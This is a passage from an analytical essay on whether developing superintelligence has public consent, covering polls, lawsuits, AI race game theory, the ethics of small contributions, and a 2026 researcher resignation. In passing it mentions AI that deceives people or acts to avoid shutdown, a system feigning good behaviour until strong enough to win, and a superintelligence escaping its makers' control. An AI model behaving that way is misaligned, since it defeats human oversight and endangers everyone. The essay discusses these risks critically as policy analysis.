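When a population rather than one person decides to take a risk, some members may not have consented to it. If the passengers vote, two relatives who want to jump can take the third along against her will. The usual justification for imposing risks by vote is that people who live together can't avoid endangering one another, so they need a fair way to decide which dangers to allow. This justification is strongest when the dangers are small and everyone wins some of the votes. It is harder to defend for a single vote about extinction, because the losers have less reason to expect that things will even out.

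### Four standards for the same launch

Imagine that a company is about to launch a superintelligence. There is a 5% chance that it will kill everyone, and otherwise people will live longer and richer lives. Nobody outside the company has had a say. Philosophers have proposed several standards for when one person may expose another to risk, and they give different answers here:

| Standard | Does the launch pass? | What would change the answer |
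|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | No | Agreement from every person on earth |
| Hypothetical consent | It depends on whom one imagines | Knowing how much risk informed people would accept |
| Fair exchange of risks | No | A binding promise to share the gains with everyone at risk |
| Democratic authorization | No | Approval by informed voters in many countries |

Nobody could meet a standard that requires consent from every person put at risk. If one person in a million objected, about 8,300 people would be refusing. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and can't give informed consent to anything so serious. The same standard would have forbidden commercial flight, since planes occasionally crash onto people on the ground who never agreed to the risk.

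Under hypothetical consent, the company must ask whether reasonable people would agree if they understood the choice. Doctors do something like this when a patient arrives unconscious. But the answer depends on what the imagined people care about. If they follow Bostrom's 97% rule, they will accept a 5% risk. On one of Jones's assumptions, they would refuse it for faster economic growth alone, where their limit would be 4.9%, but would accept up to 29% if AI also doubled their lifespan. People who judge each option by its worst outcome would probably refuse in either case. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all. Doctors also have to guess at an unconscious patient's wishes because the patient can't answer, but most people could answer if someone asked them about AI.

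Hansson himself proposes a standard of fair exchange, under which it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving is an easy case, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot poses no comparable danger to anyone at OpenAI, and nobody has promised her the medicines that AI might discover. The company could improve its case by binding itself to share the gains, but it couldn't compensate her if the gamble failed.

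Democratic authorization is the most practical of the four standards, but it is unclear who should vote. The US Congress represents about 4% of the people at risk, and there is no world parliament. Even a proper vote might not be enough. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life in international law obliges states to regulate AI's extinction risk, even though scientists disagree about its size. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty does not justify delaying protection against irreversible harm. Lawyers still dispute what exactly this principle requires. But if the argument is right, a government would have this duty even if voters approved the risk in a referendum.

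### The case for going ahead anyway

Supporters can reply that nobody voted on the car or the internet. In a free country, inventors don't normally need the public's permission, and Häggström accepts that a universal veto would have stopped the progress that made people rich. Mill would partly agree with the supporters, since he thought that someone who succeeds in a crowded profession gains from other people's losses without wronging them. By that reasoning, an AI company doesn't need permission from everyone whose job its products might take. But Häggström would want a democratic mandate for so much upheaval even if AI were certain not to kill anyone.

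The comparison with ordinary inventions is weaker when the risk is extinction. When a car maker sells a dangerous model, victims can sue, insurers can raise their prices and legislators can change the law, but all of this happens after the accident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against five AI companies, cites a November 2026 warning to investors in which Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Makers of drugs and nuclear reactors already need permission in advance, although their products could do far less damage than a hostile superintelligence.

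Another defense is that refusing to build AI also imposes deaths on people who never agreed to them. Someone with Alzheimer's disease has not consented to a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing AI above some level of capability. Critics usually answer that the disease would kill this patient, whereas a company that launched a lethal superintelligence would itself be the killer. This is a good defense of a company that chooses not to build, because nobody has a right to make it build, but a weaker defense of a government that stops others from building, because blocking help, such as an ambulance, is worse than failing to send it.

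The sick have a claim to be heard before a government imposes a moratorium. That is a reason to consult everyone, but it doesn't entitle a company to decide alone. A legislature can also lift a moratorium that turns out to be unwise, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction.

Majorities can be misinformed, too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's resignation post had more than 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. One possible explanation is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about the danger. It does suggest that public opinion can move quickly for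 reasons unrelated to evidence.

A doctor whose patient misunderstands an operation explains it again rather than operating anyway. Ignorance also may not be what makes people wary of AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey that tested 2,000 American adults on their knowledge of AI's current abilities. Among high scorers, 79% called potential human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers.

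The test had a flaw, however. Respondents got points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who already worried about AI probably scored higher. People close to the technology were less cautious, and 52% of those who worked in AI supported unrestricted development.

### The Trinity test

The closest precedent is the Trinity atomic bomb test in New Mexico in July 1945, which Häggström compares with the release of GPT-4. The physicists were almost certain from their calculations that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but the public had no say because the project was secret.

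According to a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, told her he would have stopped if the chance of an atomic explosion destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, denied that there had been any such chance. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, Compton's limit would have allowed about 7,000 expected deaths. A 10% risk of extinction, which some AI researchers think they are running, is more than 30,000 times that limit.

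The report in which Emil Konopinski and two colleagues called further work "highly desirable" dates from 1946, so nobody could have read it before the test. Häggström is therefore wrong to present it as a warning that the people in charge ignored. They were relying on earlier calculations. The report is still striking, because the three physicists wanted more work on the question even after a bomb had gone off safely.

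The Trinity test also differs from AI development in two ways that make the AI companies' position harder to defend. The physicists were at war and couldn't consult the public without telling the enemy, whereas AI companies advertise what they are building. The physicists also understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate how far the bomb was from igniting the air, and no one can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Even if the two cases were identical, Trinity wouldn't show that officials had the right to make such a decision without asking the public.

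The test did harm some people who had not agreed to it. Nobody warned the families living near the site, and fallout landed on their homes and farms. Congress made them eligible for compensation in 2025, eighty years later.

### What the public has agreed to so far

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The second condition makes public consent a separate requirement, so developers would still need it even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe.

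The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes the first 50,000 signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. The count later passed 71,000, which is less than 0.001% of humanity. The Statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public has to agree, so a government could claim to have met the condition with one favorable poll, and an opponent could insist on a worldwide vote.

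The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* accuses companies of proceeding without "broad public consent". American polls support this accusation. A 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked about superhuman AI, which it defined as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a second survey by the firm, which defined superintelligent AI as "smarter than humans at nearly everything", including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

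Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers a poll about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* concern AI in general.

| Pollster and date | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
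|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never, or only once people confirm it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as quickly as possible |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% opposed |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% in favor, 25% against |
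| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | The pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, about 25% right, 8% too slow |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, October 2026 | US adults | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% see a high risk |

These figures are less uniform than they look. The 64% in the 2025 survey combines the 30% of Americans who would never allow superhuman AI with about a third who would allow it once it was shown to be safe. In the same survey, 58% called ending disease, aging and death a good reason to develop it. Data for Progress combined a pause and a ban in one question, so we can't tell from it how many people wanted only the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not to stop it, which is compatible with opposing superintelligence.

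Campaigners have also overstated the results. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) claims that only 5% of Americans support the status quo of "fast, unregulated development", but that is the share who wanted development "as quickly as possible". A fairer measure is the 16%, still a small minority, who chose either that or normal business processes, which is how companies are developing AI now.

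None of these polls measured how large a chance of extinction people would accept in return for the benefits, which is the information a theory of consent most needs. The polls are good evidence that Americans have not agreed to superintelligence, but they covered only the United States and provide almost no evidence about what people in India or Nigeria think.

A supporter might say that people consent to the risk by using AI products. Bryson Gillette found that 46% of American adults used AI tools at least weekly. In 1748, the philosopher David Hume answered a similar argument, that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. Someone who gives up chatbots remains just as exposed to superintelligence as before. People also distinguish their own use from the larger project.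 In the Ipsos poll, 50% called AI good for them personally, while 57% called it bad for society.

### Courts and elections

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and they are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). They quote the defendants' own leaders at length, including Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon".

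The legal complaint concerns danger to health, safety and property, so a judge could rule for the plaintiffs without deciding anything about consent. But consent is part of their motive. Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* quotes Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, as demanding a freeze until people can control the technology and Americans have "a say and a stake" in what becomes of it. If the danger is as he describes, other nations should have a say too.

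If the plaintiffs won, one court would be making a decision that affects the whole world, which is what critics object to a few executives doing. The court would at least be applying a law that elected legislators wrote and can amend, and everyone would survive a freeze and could later change their minds. In mid-November the plaintiffs had only asked for a freeze, and Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reported that nothing had changed for users of existing chatbots.

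State governments, which answer to voters, have made narrower demands. Hindustan Times reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

The midterm elections earlier that November gave control of Congress to Democrats, who, Swenson writes, stress the need to regulate AI. Voters were choosing representatives with positions on many other subjects, and few saw a clear choice on AI, so the result did not approve or reject superintelligence. When AP-NORC asked in September which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

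The new Congress will have the authority to prohibit superintelligence or to permit it under conditions. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders is the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. But Mousicos noted just before the election that no federal AI law had passed, and President Trump, who can veto bills, has so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. Developing superintelligence therefore remains legal in the United States by default, which falls far short of the informed democratic decision Häggström asks for.

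The critics are therefore largely right about consent. Their point also makes "People who campaign for faster AI development are helping humanity destroy itself" too mild in one respect, because "itself" hides that a few people are endangering everyone else. But campaigners who try to persuade voters that the risk is worth taking are asking voters for consent. The complaint applies better to companies that go ahead without waiting for an answer, and to campaigners who try to keep the decision away from voters and regulators.

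## Whether one supporter, company or country changes the outcome

Companies that endanger people without asking them often reply that the danger would exist anyway, because someone worse would build the technology if they stopped. This reply disputes the premise that supporters' conduct raises the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Elon Musk has given roughly this reason for taking part in a race he considers dangerous.

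The defense claims that stopping changes nothing, because a competitor would get to the same point at about the same time, and that staying makes things safer, because whoever took over would be less careful. A company that makes no difference can't make things safer, so someone can consistently hold both claims only by believing that superintelligence will arrive at about the same time whatever the company does, but that the company can affect how safe it is. Each half of that belief needs its own evidence.

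### Why countries might race

The claim that stopping changes nothing is most familiar from arguments about the United States and China. People who make it usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by behaving badly whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, write out the payoffs as a supporter of racing would see them. Country A's payoff comes first, and only the order of the numbers matters:

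| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. With these payoffs, a country that holds back alone only falls behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these are the wrong numbers. After adjusting for the dangers of racing and the benefits of cooperation, they arrive at these:

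| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a trust dilemma. Country A should still race if country B does, but it should hold back if B holds back. Both countries can get what they most want if each is confident that the other will hold back.

People who doubt that a country gains by racing to develop AI give several reasons. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are also of little use to a country that has decided not to stop. And a country may gain less from leading than it expects. A country whose AI is fifteen steps ahead might be able to dominate its rival, but one a single step ahead probably couldn't, and the rival could close the gap by stealing the model or sabotaging the data center.

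The most important change is that winning alone is now worse than nobody racing. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy, and that the Chinese government would use superintelligence to rule the world, has no reason to accept that change. The difference between the two tables is mostly the same disagreement about danger.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a country racing to build superintelligence would endanger itself. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military. If so, they argue, nuclear-armed rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If its makers lost control of the superintelligence, they would be helpless against it. If they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government, so an American project meant to protect democracy might end it.

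This argument is clever because the dangers grow with the prize, but it doesn't establish that the dangers outweigh the prize. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and they give an example in which a selfish government would go ahead. In it, American officials see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, and they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction. They would therefore build it, because the 10% risk is smaller than the 20% risk.

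The result depends heavily on treating those two outcomes as equally bad. If China would also lose control 10% of the time, holding back means a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese domination. Building is then better only if extinction is less than 2.25 times as bad as domination. Many people who dread Chinese domination would still consider extinction more than twice as bad.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

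Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which either kind of dilemma can arise. Two countries each choose to race or to pause. The model has four main quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
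- Uncertainty, σ, is how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build a superintelligence.

If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing country wins, there is none, but pausing makes it less likely to win. Let P be a country's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let s be the chance that racing ends safely, 0.85. Define B as (1 − s)/σ. A country whose rival pauses should pause too if:

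C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^−B) × (1 − P) − 1

It should pause even if its rival races if:

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Take two evenly matched countries (P = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1). B is then 1.5, and the two thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. The payoffs to either country for three different costs of catastrophe are:

| | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
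|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses and its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

If catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma and both race. Roussel and colleagues call this Preemption. If catastrophe is five times as bad, the countries face a trust dilemma, which the researchers call Trust. If it is ten times as bad, each country should pause whatever the other does, which the researchers call Safe Harmony. A joint pause is therefore rational even if governments consider catastrophe only a little over one and a half times as bad as victory is good, provided that they accept the 15% figure and trust each other. For pausing alone to be rational, they would have to consider it almost nine times as bad.

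Their fourth situation, Subversion, arises only when one country is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause while the laggard races. By the model's own formulas, the leader would still win about 62% of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe would drop from 15% to just under 6%, so its pause would not be the futile gesture that critics warn about. When the countries are evenly matched, a lone pause reduces the chance of catastrophe only to about 12%. A pause therefore does the most good when the leader makes it, and American companies are in the lead.

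The model makes pausing look better than it would be in reality. A country that "pauses" in the model can still build superintelligence first, and without risk, so "pausing" there means developing it slowly and carefully. Under a true moratorium, no country would win. The model also assumes that each country is a single rational decision-maker that chooses once, whereas real politicians face elections and can change their minds.

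Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the harm as great, citing open letters, polls and the safety summits of 2023 and 2024. That evidence is getting old, and the American government has since published an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins.

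### Would a pause hand the lead to China?

Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence by warning that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

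Scher and colleagues work at MIRI and want a worldwide halt, but they estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If that is right, an indefinite American halt would achieve little by itself, but the United States could pause for several months without falling behind, contrary to the claim that any pause gives the lead away. Catching up is also easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that followers can train their models on the leader's output, and would have less to copy if the leader stopped.

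A company's plan is also different from a national program. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, American racing may create the rival it is meant to beat, by convincing Chinese officials that they have to race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point, but they decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. People who are sure that China will race will think this avoids their main worry.

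In a trust dilemma, much depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful that they can, because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. That is doubtful, since companies use the same general models for customer service and for AI research. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor the chips instead. Their draft treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires anyone keeping more than 16 top-end chips together (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) to house them in a monitored site. Compliance would be easier to check, but the restriction would be severe, because several models already on sale in 2025 had exceeded the training limit.

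### Harm in very small pieces

Governments and leading companies can at least hope to influence their rivals. A typical supporter is one person among thousands or millions, so the claim that stopping changes nothing seems much stronger for them.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has plainly done wrong. If each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of any one bean, but they would all still go hungry. Glover thought each bandit should count as having done a hundredth of the total harm.

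Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody noticeably on its own.

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan argues that small acts can matter because of their average effects. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever 25 have been sold. A customer who buys one will probably change nothing, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 birds, an average of one bird per purchase. Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have so much waste and slack that the chance of triggering an order may be far smaller than 1 in 25. Julia Nefsky objects that some harms have no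 sharp threshold.

AI fits Kagan's reasoning fairly well, because even a tiny contribution might bring superintelligence slightly closer. Suppose that delaying it by a year would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which is slightly more than the break-even level for people alive today. That would save 83 million lives on average. Since a year has 525,600 minutes, anyone who hastens superintelligence by one minute causes about 158 expected deaths. If superintelligence would end all other deaths, the same person also prevents about 118, the number of people who die each minute, so the net loss is about 40 expected lives.

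Both figures become zero if other people fill the gap. If a spare bandit is waiting to replace each of the hundred, a bandit who goes home doesn't save anyone's lunch. Engineers are often replaceable in this way, since a company that loses one will hire another. But replacements are rarely perfect. If the next-best candidate would do 95% as much, the first engineer still accounts for the other 5%.

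The excuse that others would have done it anyway also has a problem when everyone uses it. If five companies could each build a superintelligence in the same month, each could truthfully say that the other four would have done it without them. If that cleared them, none of the five would have contributed to the resulting disaster, although it wouldn't have happened without the group. Parfit's answer, that they did it together, is much more plausible. Even if one company's withdrawal probably wouldn't help because the others would continue, that is a poor reason to say it had no part in the result. A critic of such a company would need to reword the premise, because the conduct of all five together raises the danger.

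### Campaigners, investors and users

Campaigners may be harder to replace than engineers. Most campaigns for faster AI oppose regulation, and regulation could stop other companies from taking over work that one company gives up. Suppose a law would delay superintelligence by six months, and a lobbyist reduces its chance of passing by one in a thousand. On average, that lobbyist hastens superintelligence by about 263 minutes. With the figures above, this causes about 41,500 expected deaths and prevents about 31,000. Both numbers are zero if the lobbyist has no effect on the vote, and both are smaller if the law would only have moved the work abroad, because the delay would then have been less than six months.

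An investor who buys new shares in an AI company gives it money to spend on chips. Buying existing shares from another shareholder gives the company nothing directly, though the demand may help it raise money later. If other investors are waiting to buy, one of them will take the place of an investor who stays away.

A single user has a tiny effect. A $20 monthly subscription adds up to $240 a year, while American capital spending on AI is forecast to exceed $600 billion in 2026. If all the subscription money went into development and progress were proportional to spending, one subscriber would hasten superintelligence by about an eightieth of a second. On net, about one expected life would be lost for every 120 subscribers. This estimate is almost certainly too high, because much of the money pays for answering the user's own questions and extra spending brings diminishing returns. Using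 a chatbot can count as a contribution in Glover's sense, but it is hard to see that contribution as serious.

### Do careful people make it safer?

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams used the case to argue that good results aren't all that matters, because taking the job would go against everything George stands for. By taking the job, though, George would probably slow the research down. Safety-minded people who join AI companies differ from George because they usually work hard and well, which benefits their employers.

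Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, argue that such work can make the eventual disaster worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. Giving it to her would be a mistake, because she would fall from higher up. The argument about AI has the same four steps:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful the AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
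3. Safety work postpones the first failure until the AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Safety work might prevent the failure altogether, but it would have to be extraordinarily good. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. Suppose that without safety work, a weak system is certain to kill exactly that many. With safety work, the chance of failure falls to 1%, but a failure would then kill everyone. The expected number of deaths rises from 10,000 to 83 million. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone can get the chance of failure much below 1%, because safety depends on fallible people and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision.

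This calculation assumes that the early accident stops developers from building more powerful systems. If they fix the fault and carry on, the more powerful system arrives anyway, with less safety work behind it. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. You obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be bigger. They reply that nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. So the argument works only if small failures make people stop. The break-ins of 2026 embarrassed several companies but did not stop any of them.

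Cappelen and Hawthorne, writing with Simon Goldstein, have also argued that preventing small accidents removes the warnings that might win support for a ban. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred reply in *Automation and Its Discontents* that companies could present a small accident as a technical glitch, and that a very large one might come too late. There may be no warning at all if a dangerous AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer that they never proposed causing accidents, only working harder to turn them into policy.

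Sterri and Skjelbred accept that some safety work speeds up AI. Their example, which is the best real one, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it toward the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, and it helped to make chatbots reliable enough to sell. Other safety work, such as testing whether a model is too dangerous to release, can give developers a reason to stop. A reader on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, objected that the paper overlooks a halt to AI development, the measure many safety advocates want most. If the paper's argument is sound, it is a stronger case for a halt than for the AI companies.

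Anthropic is the clearest recent example of a company trying to be careful while still competing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

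In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week training delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Around 94% of the delay is therefore lost, which isn't surprising when competitors and Anthropic's own smaller projects continue. This is fairly good evidence that one company can't do much by stopping, though a longer halt might have a different effect.

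But if a year's delay removes one percentage point of risk, the two-and-a-half-day delay from Anthropic's decision would save about 570,000 expected lives and lose about 425,000. If effects are proportional, an engineer whose work let that training run start an hour earlier would bring dangerous capabilities forward by about three and a half minutes, for a net loss of over 140 expected lives. The estimate also leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves with six extra weeks of safety work on its own model. On the other hand, a delay could let a less careful company take the lead. Nobody has measured either effect, so the claim that staying makes things safer remains unproven.

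The claim that "people who campaign for faster AI development are helping humanity destroy itself" can't be dismissed by saying that someone else would build AI anyway. If the critics are right about the danger, "helping" is a fair word for campaigners who have a real chance of defeating a rule that would bind every company, or of persuading two governments that they have to race. It exaggerates the role of someone who only posts enthusiastically about AI and whose posts change nobody's vote, investment or policy.

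## What supporters believe, and when they can be blamed

To blame supporters, a critic has to show that they know about the danger or should know. Several heads of leading AI companies have acknowledged it in public, which seems to show that they know. But the danger is that superintelligence would kill everyone, including them and their children, and many people find it hard to believe that anyone who expected this would keep building it.

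For most employees, the answer to the puzzle is that resigning wouldn't protect them. Suppose an engineer's work raises the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million, roughly the effect of hastening superintelligence by half a minute on the last section's figures. If the engineer values their own life at $10 million, the figure American policymakers use for a life, the added risk costs them ten cents. Even a purely selfish engineer who was completely convinced of the danger would therefore still go to work. The same work causes 83 expected deaths, before counting any lives AI might save, and nearly all those deaths would be other people's.

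Chief executives have more influence, so their behavior is harder to explain. Even so, an executive who could cut the risk by one percentage point would gain a benefit that policymakers value at $100,000 per person. A billionaire would presumably pay more for it, but might also stand to lose a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

People usually give one of five explanations for why builders carry on, and different evidence would favor each:

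| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| They don't believe in the danger | They are calmer in private than in public |
| They accept the gamble | They would continue even if every competitor agreed to stop |
| They think competitors are worse | They support a halt that binds everyone |
| They deceive themselves | Their worries fade as their careers come to depend on the work |
| The pay keeps them there | They leave or speak out once they have their money |

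More than one of these can be true of the same person. Until 2026, most of the evidence about supporters' beliefs came from chief executives' speeches, which are a poor guide to what anyone thinks in private.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In posts quoted by TheWrap (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He added that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press had told him privately that they were afraid.

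Coxon also explained why they carry on. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, though, he thought the Hugging Face break-in had made an agreement between American companies more likely, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

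Two colleagues who had not resigned agreed with him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". In a second post he said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, and said it was happening faster than the company had expected.

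Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He said developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers. He wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and he hoped his own research would make extinction less likely.

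Anthropic declined to comment on the posts, according to *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (International Business Times). In its August risk assessment, the company had rated the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through automated research as low, but said it was less confident of this than before. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

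The chief executives answered indirectly. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its competitors. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed permanent access for independent evaluators, shared safety standards among companies in democratic countries, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no such commitment, according to LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026).

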